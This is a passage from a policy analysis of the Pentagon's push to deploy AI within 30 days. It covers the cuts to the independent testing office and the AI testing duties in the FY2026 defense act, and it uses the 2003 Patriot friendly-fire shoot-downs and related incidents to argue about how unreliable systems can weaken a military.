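| Step | Assumption | Working days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated security scan and performance benchmarks | Courtney's 72 hours | 3 |
| People grade the answers to 3,000 typical prompts | Ten graders, five minutes per answer | 3 |
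| Testers attack the model with hostile prompts | One small team | 5 |
| Trial in a working office | Two weeks of normal use | 10 |

This fills the month and leaves no time to fix a fault and test again, unless some of the steps run at the same time. The prompts, graders and office all have to be ready on the day of release. It would still be a decent check of a tool that drafts memos.

A weapon has to be tested beyond its AI model. The Pentagon's manual divides testing into tests of the model alone, of the model inside a larger system, and of the whole system in realistic operations. Testers can speed up the first kind by adding computers, but field trials need people, test ranges and equipment. A service would need about 3,000 runs without an error to be confident that a drone's software picks the wrong target less than once in a thousand runs, which would take 150 days at 20 field runs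 a day. A simulator can supply many of those runs, but the results are reliable only if it closely resembles the battlefield.

The 30-day rule is less strict than it looks, for two reasons. The 30 days start at public release, so if a vendor hands over its model two months earlier, testers have about three months. Hegseth also asks that the department be able to deploy models within 30 days, not that it deploy every new model everywhere. The CDAO could put a new model on GenAI.mil after a month while a targeting cell kept an older one that had passed longer tests. Officials may not feel free to do this, however, because Hegseth also writes that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old".

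### The evidence of delay

The reformers' most specific complaints come from Courtney, who writes that an authorization to operate routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. He gives no source for the figure, so it is best treated as an insider's estimate. If it is right, the forces can hardly keep up with the market. If a vendor releases a model every three months and approval takes six, two newer models are out by the time the first is cleared.

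Some of this time is spent repeating evaluations. Courtney gives the example of a tool that the Air Force has certified for predicting faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's test authority would evaluate it from scratch and would not have to read the Air Force's results. Each service decides for itself how much evidence is enough, and there is no joint standard for when one service should accept another's work. Courtney also cites a 2023 GAO finding that the department had no general guidance for its components on acquiring AI.

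GAO's *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (December 2025) reports that the Pentagon's test policies were not fully consistent with four leading practices: involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds, using digital replicas of a system, and collecting users' feedback during development. This supports the reformers' view that the old process is slow, because testers who first see a design when it is finished can only report faults when they take longest to fix. But GAO's remedy was to involve testers sooner, which still requires a testing workforce.

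Contracting seems to have taken longer than security approval for some of the eight companies whose AI the Pentagon approved for classified networks in May 2026. They were still finalizing the details of their contracts when the approval came, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026).

Congress also accepts part of the complaint. In the fiscal 2026 act, it ordered mandatory timelines for the officials who authorize cloud services, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes. Such deadlines make officials decide sooner but still allow them to refuse authorization.

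### The cut to the independent testing office

The critics' best evidence begins with the reasons Congress created an independent testing office. It established the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after a 91–5 vote in the Senate. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* traces the decision to years of failures, above all those of two weapons. Troops in Vietnam discovered the M16 rifle's faults in combat, and soldiers died as a result. The Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun, was a costly and embarrassing failure that did so badly in tests that the Pentagon canceled it in 1985. Checking weapons against a specification is not enough to catch such problems, because a weapon can meet every technical requirement and still be of little use in a fight.

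These cases are more than 40 years old and neither weapon used AI. The Patriot missile system, whose automated functions played a part in shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003, is a closer parallel. But the older cases show the two ways a military can learn about a defect.

Hegseth ordered the cut on May 27, 2025, in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder for the department to deploy the best systems quickly. He limited the office to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. Everyone else was to get a layoff notice within seven days, and contractor support was to end in the same week. Hegseth claimed the cut would save more than $300 million a year. He did not mention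 AI, but he used the same standard as in the AI strategy eight months later, which protects functions required by statute and requires the rest to be justified by speed.

The office had 126 civilian positions before the cut, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Washington Times (2025) gave a lower count at the time of the cut, 82 civilians and 12 people in uniform. By any of these counts, the office lost well over half its civilian staff.

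The number of programs the office oversees also fell. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the number had stayed between 237 and 266 for four years, then dropped from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The staff cuts do not explain every removal. GAO found that some programs had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and the office had decided that others no longer needed oversight. POGO, which counts 99 removals instead of 92, notes that the office dropped operational testing of the Army's new rifle, a surprising choice given the history of the M16. Even with fewer programs to oversee, the office went from about 2.5 programs per civilian employee to nearly 6.

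Some former senior defense officials accepted that the cut could speed up fielding but said it risked losing an "honest broker", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. Hegseth's word "redundant" has some basis, because the military services run most of the tests themselves. But the service that tests a weapon is usually the one that wants it, and the director's office existed to check what that service reported.

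A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programs. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise, according to Breaking Defense. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when Hegseth ended contractor support, because an outside research center stored the data for it.

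The action officers who assess individual programs told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". These officers have an interest in a larger office, and they were describing a risk, not a defect that had already reached troops. Documentation matters because even when an operational test doesn't stop a flawed weapon, the units that receive it can often learn about the flaw from the test results and work around it.

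The published totals don't separate AI programs from the rest, so it is hard to say what has happened to them. Many AI projects would not be on the list anyway, since the law guarantees oversight only for major programs. Others use the middle tier of acquisition, a faster pathway for prototypes and early fielding. Only 15 of about 110 efforts on that pathway were on the list in February 2026, according to a letter from members of the armed services committees that Senator Warren's office (2026) published in August. Action officers told GAO that the services could use the pathway to avoid certain tests. In its letter to the committees, GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the testing office to oversee programs on the pathway. The testing office also wrote the Pentagon's manual on testing AI, and it now has far fewer people to check that programs follow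 it.

Congress has pushed back a little. The fiscal 2026 act amended the U.S. Code to require the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties. Another provision bars the secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams, which during operational tests attack a system as an enemy would, without first giving Congress a certification.

The lawmakers wrote in August that the Pentagon had still supplied no analysis to justify the cut and had acted on none of the 13 recommendations GAO made in December. They also said that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31. The reports are an important public record of what the tests find, and their absence makes it harder for critics to show how many defects testing catches or for Hegseth to show that it catches few.

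### Tests and signatures

The two sides are often talking about different rules. Some rules require someone to run a system and see what happens, while others only record that an official has approved it. The department loses little knowledge if it drops a signature, but if it drops a test, it misses something it would have learned about the system.

The Pentagon's manual requires government test data to be independent of the data on which the contractor trained the model. A model may have memorized its training examples, so its score on them is a poor guide to how it will handle new cases. Waiving the rule would save the time needed to collect fresh data but leave the department with a score that it shouldn't trust. Some of the delay in testing is avoidable, however. Courtney points out that the services label their data differently, so testers who receive a model from another service may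 have to reformat their own data before they can begin. A common labeling standard would save that time without weakening the test.

Authorization to operate is a harder case because only some repeat reviews are redundant. If the Air Force has approved a tool for its cloud network and the Navy wants the same version, with the same settings, on an equivalent network, a second full review would mostly confirm the first. The Navy could accept the Air Force's findings at little risk. But the Army also requires a separate assessment when a tool moves from its office network to devices in the field. Reviewers are likely to learn something new from that assessment, because a field device may go days without a network connection or updates, and an enemy may capture it.

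The same requirement can therefore be a test in one setting and a formality in another, depending on what has changed since the last check and whether a bad result could change the decision. The Pentagon's limit on repeat safety reviews of counter-drone systems comes close to this standard. Signatures also have some value. They show who accepted a risk, and people tend to prepare more carefully when they have to persuade somebody, but one or two signatures are usually enough.

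The Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that are not in statute, which include many of the most informative ones, such as independent test data. It cannot waive a report that Congress required by law, even if nobody reads it. A better mandate would direct the board to focus on repeated approvals and require it to explain, before waiving a test, how the department will otherwise get the same information.

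### The fiscal 2026 act

President Trump signed the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 on December 18, 2025, three weeks before Hegseth's memo. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act and note that many aim at faster adoption. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) describes a broader overhaul of how the Pentagon buys major systems. Congress was thus willing to speed up adoption, but it also imposed assessment and security duties that the board cannot waive.

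| Section | Duty | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1512 | Write a security and governance policy for all military AI, covering threats such as poisoned data and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) | June 16, 2026 |
| 1513 | Develop a security framework for AI suppliers | Progress report by June 16, 2026 |
| 1533 | Create a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, then assess all major AI systems | Team by June 1, 2026; framework by June 1, 2027; assessments by January 1, 2028 |
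| 1534 | Set up a task force on isolated computing environments for trying out AI | April 1, 2026 |
| 1535 | Form a senior committee on advanced AI, including its risks | April 1, 2026; report by January 31, 2027 |
| 6603 | Write policies on testing standards for public AI models that intelligence agencies use in classified settings | Not stated in the research service's summary |

The most important of these for testing is *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (U.S. Congress, 2025). Its assessment framework must contain performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and documentation rules. Riskier uses must get deeper assessments, and the Pentagon must have ways to rely on assessments by other agencies. Reformers should welcome both features, because they would spare low-risk tools from heavy testing and reduce repeated work.

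The schedule is hard to reconcile with the 30-day rule. The framework is not due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to finish its assessments. By then vendors will have replaced today's models several times. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the team will fall behind the technology, and Courtney notes that the framework will arrive too late for the seven Pace-Setting Projects. The department can follow both instructions by deploying first and assessing later, but then the assessment will come too late to inform the decision to field a model and will inform only its replacement.

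The definition of a "major" system also leaves a gap. A system counts only if it has at least 500 users a year, among other conditions. GenAI.mil easily passes that threshold, but a targeting tool that 40 officers use would not, however dangerous its mistakes. Basumallik and colleagues make the same point about powerful systems that only a few people can use. The act tells the team to write guidelines for evaluating future models generally, but it requires assessments only of the major ones.

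The conflict with the memo is more direct on security. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh the benefit of reducing security risks against the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment. In his memo, Hegseth has already put speed ahead of concerns about "imperfect alignment." If his officials treat that judgment as final, they will not be doing the weighing that Congress ordered.

The framework must also cover compliance with ethical principles, which the Congressional Research Service takes to mean the department's own. The Pentagon's 2020 principles call for AI to be equitable, but Hegseth said in his speech that the days of "equitable AI" were gone and redefined responsible AI as truthful, secure and lawful. Section 1533 does not list the principles, so the CDAO, which leads the team, may apply Hegseth's version.

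Courtney finds another gap that neither Hegseth nor Congress has closed. The act's security rules and the Pentagon's operational tests are separate, and neither requires testers to attack an AI model as a formal stage of testing. A model might therefore do well in realistic trials and still fail when an enemy feeds it a carefully altered image. Courtney wants such attacks to be a mandatory stage of testing for every AI program. This would add a test while the department is trying to have fewer, but such tests can find problems that an office review would miss.

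It is unclear how far the Pentagon has carried out the act. By June 30, 2026, three months after the senior committee's deadline, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that it existed, though the department does not have to announce it. They also could not tell whether the procurement review that Trump ordered in June would consider the team's work. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 act includes an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework" and a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. If both become law, the Barrier Removal Board will not be able to waive either.

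## The case that unreliable systems weaken a military, and the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Skipping tests can get a system into use sooner, but critics of the speed-first view argue that an unreliable system can leave a force weaker than it would be without one. They want military advantage as much as Hegseth does, so their argument does not depend on objecting to AI in war. The best-documented example is the US Army's Patriot air-defense system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

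### How errors weaken a force

The most direct harm is fratricide, in which a force attacks its own or allied personnel. The force loses people and equipment, and may also lose an ally's confidence.

Errors also lead operators to distrust a system and then avoid it or work around it, and the workaround can be dangerous. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with an oil tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors. Operators told Navy investigators that they regularly disabled the navigation system's touch screen to avoid turning the rudder by accident. The ship's commander, who did not understand some of the automated functions, had grown used to running the system in a backup mode that lacked its built-in safeguards. He switched to that mode about an hour before the collision.

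Distrust can also end a program. The Federal Aviation Administration spent more than $3.5 billion on an automated air traffic control system before abandoning it in the 1990s. Controllers were reluctant to accept the system, and tests suggested that it might be too unreliable to use, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting equipment to its operators.

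Commanders respond to errors with restrictions. After a friendly-fire incident, a commander can't redesign the software or retrain every crew mid-campaign, but he can order crews not to fire the weapon. The quickest order to write bans all firing, even in situations where the weapon works well.

Finally, an enemy may exploit the failures. A given version of a program tends to repeat a mistake when the same conditions recur, so an enemy who discovers those conditions can recreate them. For example, he might send cheap decoys that the software classifies as missiles, so that the defender wastes interceptors on them. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recommends adversarial testing for this reason. The Patriot incidents don't support this part of the argument, because nobody reports that Iraqi forces caused or exploited them.

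If operators work around a system or commanders switch it off, the months that the force gained by skipping a test are worth little.

### Patriot before the war

A Patriot battery has a radar that tracks objects in the sky, software that classifies them, and launchers that a crew oversees from a control van. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only when an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

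John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a US system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been hostile, and there would have been no time to discuss it. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft, enemy aircraft and missiles all fly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

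That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews used Patriot against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for a person to manage each step. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft, but none was hit, and the Army came home very pleased with the system. The Army then reduced the training and experience of its crews. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against reliance on the automatic mode, and says he "got nowhere" with the officials responsible.

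*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that official guidance had made automatic engagement the default by 2002. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Hawley's 2007 report found that developers had not fully corrected the problem and that trainers had not taught crews about it. Patriot's culture instead emphasized reacting "quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army often put inexperienced soldiers in key crew positions, and its board of inquiry later criticized their training as rote drills that left little room for judgment.

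Hawley has an obvious interest in showing that his warning was right. But the Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the defense secretary, also concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to the war in Iraq.

### Three incidents in Iraq

The coalition deployed about 60 Patriot fire units in 2003 to stop ballistic missiles. The units could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. According to the Defense Science Board, they had no assigned role against aircraft. Patriots therefore endangered friendly planes mainly when the software misclassified a plane as a missile, which happened twice.

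#### The British Tornado

The first loss was a Royal Air Force Tornado fighter-bomber, on March 22 or 23 (accounts differ on the date). Both crew members died.

Brookings, drawing on the British defence ministry's inquiry, reports that the battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through another battery, so they had a limited picture of the aircraft around them.

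The software then classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. A second safeguard, identification friend or foe (IFF), should have caught the error. Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio query, but either the Tornado's transponder or the battery's ability to receive the signal failed. The battery's crew had only the computer's classification and almost no time to question it. The British inquiry put the time at about one minute, as Ding notes, while Hawley gives less than ten seconds, though they may be timing different parts of the sequence. The crew fired in what they believed was self-defense, which their rules permitted.

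It is unclear which mode the battery was in. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. If this was one of those incidents, a person was formally in control but added nothing to the decision.

#### The F-16

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot believed an enemy air-defense system was tracking him and fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. Ding reports that pilots feared flying in airspace covered by Patriots because the radars so often locked on to their aircraft.

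This incident shows that an unreliable system can affect people who don't operate it. When friendly radars regularly treat friendly aircraft as possible targets, it is harder for a pilot to recognize a real threat. The incident doesn't show the dangers of automatic engagement, because the battery never fired.

#### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders apparently wanted a second look before Patriot fired, so units put their launchers on standby. The software could then stay in automatic mode without firing until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, this precaution contributed to the next shoot-down, about a week after the F-16 incident:

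1. Electromagnetic interference produced a radar track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding explains that such "ghost tracks" could appear when several Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He wanted to prepare to fire, not to fire.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot it under pressure.
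4. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a new type that uses its own seeker near the end of its flight. There was no ballistic missile for the seeker to find, but there was a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor destroyed it and killed the pilot.

The Center for Naval Analyses, in a 2019 study that Brookings quotes, said instead that Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". The human check failed in both accounts, but the remedies differ. If Hawley is right that nobody decided to shoot, the designers should have made it impossible to confuse preparing to fire with firing. If the center is right, the operator needed better training and a second source of information.

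The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crew had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### The orders that followed

Patriot units work under the Air Force's operational control. After the second shoot-down, the Air Force took away their authority to fire, even in self-defense, and required specific permission for each shot. A ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a unit to ask for permission. In Hawley's judgment, the order "took Patriot out of the fight", and the units fired no more missiles during the campaign.

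This is the best evidence for the claim that restrictions can cancel a system's benefits. The coalition had shipped dozens of fire units to the Gulf, and within two weeks of the first error they were almost useless for their main task. The order did no harm in the end, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas the units defended, but nobody could have known that when the Air Force issued it.

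Some restrictions lasted much longer. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held authority over any Patriot shot. Under an Army manual cited by Brookings, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, though they typically still engage ballistic missiles automatically. The Army also added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to explicitly consent to each engagement. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley calls the feature "a step back from fully automated engagement operations".

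The later rules are more sensible than the first order because they preserve a fast response when an incoming missile requires it, but sacrifice speed where friendly aircraft are at risk. The Army could have adopted them before the war, since it already knew about the misclassifications.

### What the 18 percent measures

People discussing these incidents usually say that 18 percent of Patriot engagements were fratricides. That figure matches Hawley's 2007 report, which counts 11 engagements by US units, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18.2 percent) against friendly aircraft.

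Ding gives 25 percent instead, counting three incidents in 12 engagements. He includes the F-16 incident, which was friendly fire but involved an aircraft shooting at a Patriot, so 18 percent is the better figure for Patriot's own shots.

Even that figure is a rough guide to how Patriot would perform in another war. If we treat each engagement as an independent trial, two errors in 11 give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 52 percent for the long-run error rate. The rate also depends on whether errors are counted per engagement or per sortie. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days, and Patriots shot down two aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. That rate could reasonably reassure a pilot, but not a commander who learns that nearly a fifth of his engagements hit friendly aircraft.

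Neither rate reflects the benefit of Patriot's missile defense in Iraq, which the Defense Science Board called "a substantial success". Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. However, the board noted that they were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight, which made them easier to hit in some respects.

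This gives defenders of speed a strong argument. In the last days of the 1991 war, a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud, which hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. If one of the nine Iraqi missiles in 2003 had done similar harm, it would have killed far more people than the three airmen who died in the shoot-downs. A commander who had to choose between a flawed Patriot and no Patriot should have taken the Patriot.

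But before the war the Army could have repaired the IFF equipment, taught crews about the known errors, or set up safe return corridors for aircraft, as the Defense Science Board recommended afterward. Even if an imperfect system is much better than none, it may still be much worse than the same system with its known faults corrected.

### Rare errors and rarer targets

Crews could trust Patriot's classifications less in Iraq than its designers expected, even though the software was the same. This was because the base rate of enemy missiles was low, meaning they were rare compared with friendly aircraft. Over 30 days, the batteries faced nine missiles amid about 41,000 friendly sorties, which the Defense Science Board rounds to 4,000 sorties per missile.

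Suppose that Patriot detects every real missile and raises a false alarm on a fraction *f* of friendly sorties. The share of alarms that are real is then

9 / (9 + 41,000 × *f*)

The error rates in this table are illustrative and do not come from measurements of Patriot. The last row assumes a heavy missile attack, the situation in which the automatic mode made sense.

| Real missiles | Friendly sorties | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
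| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 41,000 | 1 per 2,000 sorties | About 20 | About 31% |
| 9 | 41,000 | 1 per 10,000 sorties | About 4 | About 69% |
| 500 | 41,000 | 1 per 2,000 sorties | About 20 | About 96% |

In the first row, the software correctly classifies 99.95 percent of friendly flights, but more than two-thirds of its alarms are false. A crew that fired at every alarm would shoot at about 20 friendly aircraft. In the third row, crews could trust the same software nearly as much as the Army taught them to. The crews had trained for heavy missile attacks but faced very few missiles in the war.

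The table understates the difficulty, because several batteries could observe each aircraft many times. The Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. Even at an error rate of one per million, two million observations would produce two misclassifications.

An independent check can greatly reduce false alarms. If a working IFF signal screened out 19 of every 20 false alarms in the first row, only one would remain, and 90 percent of alarms would be real. The checks were weak in Iraq, where the board found that IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" because its links to other radars and headquarters were limited.

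The base rate also affects testing. If testers fly 100 missiles and 100 friendly aircraft past a battery that has one false alarm per 2,000 friendly flights, there is a 95 percent chance that they will see no false alarms. They would then report a perfect score, and the crews would go to war believing it. As in the earlier drone example, finding such a rare error would take thousands of runs.

The same arithmetic applies to any tool that searches for something rare, such as software for finding missile launchers among a city's trucks. A commander cannot work out from a developer's accuracy figure how often an alarm will be right unless he also knows how common the target is where he will use the tool.

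### Was haste to blame?

Patriot is a poor example of a rushed purchase. Its development began in the 1960s, and the Army had fielded it 19 years before the shoot-downs. Tests and exercises had already revealed both the misclassifications and the IFF failures. The Defense Science Board remained "puzzled" that the IFF problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly.

More time and more tests would not necessarily have saved the three airmen, because the Army failed to use the information its tests had already produced. This weakens the use of the Patriot shoot-downs as an argument for slower adoption in general. It also weakens the case for treating tests as the obstacle, since the tests had worked.

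Ding blames the way the military develops software. Under the "waterfall" method, officials write the requirements first, a contractor builds to them, and soldiers try the product near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much. Hawley's account supports this. He describes a process in which information flows only one way and program offices worry mainly about schedule and budget. Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, built software that met the requirements, and the crews had to cope with whatever it could not do.

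Ding contrasts his explanation with two older ones. Followers of the sociologist Charles Perrow hold that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to react. Other scholars reply that some organizations, such as the crews of nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers, run dangerous systems safely because they keep experienced people in charge and constantly look for signs of trouble. Perrow's theory suggests keeping the most dangerous combinations of speed and complexity out of service, the second theory suggests investing in crews, and Ding would involve the crews in design from the start.

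The F/A-18 case fits Perrow's theory fairly well, since it combined interference, a misunderstood order and an interceptor with its own seeker. The Tornado case fits less well, because testers had already seen that kind of misclassification. Both cases support the argument for better crews, although Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have done much with so little time and information. He is probably right about the final seconds, but experienced officers might have refused beforehand to leave the automatic mode on.

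Ding's remedy partly supports the case made by Hegseth, who wants developers and users to learn from each other quickly. Ding's positive example is Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit whose planning tool helped schedule the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The tool began to fail as the number of flights grew, but within 12 hours the team had made several fixes with help from its users. The program that Kessel Run replaced had begun in 2006 and still had little contact with its users a decade later.

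The Patriot failure at Dhahran supports the same point. Patriot tracked incoming missiles less precisely when its computer ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the system running so long. Faster contact between programmers and soldiers could have saved lives.

But Ding is arguing for earlier feedback rather than earlier fielding. He wants operators to find the flaws while engineers can still change the design. Kabul was also only one operation, and Ding doubts that Kessel Run's methods suit systems such as nuclear command and control.

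Patriot's history suggests that a force does not automatically learn what it needs to know by using a system. The Army used Patriot in combat in 1991 and drew the wrong lesson, because success was easy to see and near misses were not. It then relied more heavily on the automatic mode for 12 years. Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 risks repeating this mistake because it orders measures of speed and use but no count of near misses.

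The Army learned less than it should have, even from the fatal errors. In 2006 it tested new Patriot software written partly to address the problems of 2003. Hawley, who took part, reports that simulated fratricides and the conditions behind them were "still all-too-frequent". The request to release the software mostly omitted the human problems and described the system as fine. According to Armed Forces Journal, the head of the independent testing office later said that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Hegseth cut that office's staff in 2025.

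Patriot's classification rules were also very different from a modern AI model, which learns from examples and is harder to predict, so the technical details of 2003 may be a weak guide to how such models fail. The lessons about people probably carry over better. Hawley argues that humans are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, a weakness that experiments on automation bias also address. A general he worked for described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that a crew without the training to question a system turns it into a fully automatic one, regardless of the rules on human control.

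### Aegis and the USS Vincennes

If Patriot crews trusted the machine too much, giving people more control would probably not be enough to fix the problem, judging by the Navy's experience with Aegis, a ship-based system that can do much the same things.

Both systems can leave identification to a person, identify objects automatically, recommend a target, or fire unless someone intervenes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the two services used these options very differently. The Army made automatic engagement the default. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, even when the automatic functions were on. A 1991 training manual warned the sailors that the IFF equipment might be faulty.

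On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The official investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly shown the plane climbing. The crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might, and took it for an Iranian F-14. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had about four minutes between first detecting the aircraft and deciding to fire.

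Details in Ding cast doubt on whether the computer was right and the people were wrong, and on whether more automation would have saved the airliner. Aegis displayed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to work that out by comparing readings taken at different times. An engineer with combat experience had argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s. According to one reconstruction, Aegis may also have changed the airliner's track number without alerting the crew. When they asked about the old number, it belonged to a US Navy plane that was landing on a carrier.

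On this account, the Aegis data was accurate, but poor design led the operators to a wrong belief. The case therefore supports the argument that unreliable systems are dangerous, provided that "system" includes the display and the people reading it. Aegis would have passed a technical test that checked only whether it recorded the right altitude.

The shoot-downs can't show which service had the better approach. The Vincennes killed nearly a hundred times as many people as the Patriots did in 2003, but an airliner carries far more people than a fighter, and there are too few incidents to compare rates.

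### The Red Sea and Kuwait

More recent losses are often cited in the same debate, and they need careful handling.

Late on December 21, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was accompanying in the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The two aviators ejected safely. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) summarizes the Navy's 152-page investigation, which found the incident entirely avoidable. A rapid series of mistakes followed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

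This comes closer than the Patriot shoot-downs to a case against haste, because the crew's training was rushed. But the investigation does not show that the Navy had bought a new system too quickly. It supports the narrower warning that a force may get less from its tools than it expected if it fields them faster than it can train people and maintain equipment.

On March 2, 2026, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and that it was investigating the cause (Jennings, 2026, *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti 'friendly fire', crews eject*).

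Some commentators quickly connected the loss to automation. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait* (2026) presented it as a warning about AI systems and said the general consensus pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot. But the Wall Street Journal's sources said a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the American jets, according to NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, also reported that ground-based systems were no longer the main explanation.

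No published finding from the investigation has come to light. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that a Congressional Research Service tally lists the jets as lost to friendly fire, but that listing does not explain why anyone fired. If a pilot did shoot them down, the incident is not evidence that automated weapons are unreliable. It might even favor more automation, since better identification software could have warned him. It is also unclear whether the American jets were transmitting their IFF codes, so equipment or procedure may also have contributed.

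The opposite kind of failure occurred the previous day, when an Iranian drone hit Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six US soldiers. It was the deadliest attack on American troops of the war. According to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), radar and other defenses did not detect the drone and no alarm sounded. A more sensitive detector might have warned the soldiers, but it would have produced more false alarms in the crowded airspace where the F-15Es were flying unless it was also better at telling drones from friendly aircraft.

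## The claim that assurance makes adoption faster

Faults the Army already knew about helped take Patriot out of combat in 2003, so fixing them first might have kept it in use. Some current and former officials argue more generally that assurance makes adoption faster. Assurance means producing evidence that a system does what it should, and fails tolerably, under the conditions in which people will use it. Before 2026 the Pentagon did much of this work under the name "responsible AI", which also covered ethics and law.

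Pentagon leaders have mostly made two similar but weaker claims, that a military can be fast and careful at the same time and that careful work can give it better systems. Even if both are true, care might not bring those systems into use any sooner.

### From the 2020 principles to the 2026 memorandum

None of the five ethical principles that the defense secretary adopted in February 2020 mentions speed. Two are about conduct. "Responsible" means that people exercise judgment and answer for what a system does, and "equitable" means that the department tries to minimize unintended bias. The other three come close to technical requirements. "Traceable" calls for data sources and methods that someone can audit, "reliable" for defined uses and testing throughout a system's life, and "governable" for a way to detect unintended behavior and switch the system off. Courtney notes that the department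 based the principles on the law of war, the Constitution and the federal statutes on the armed forces.

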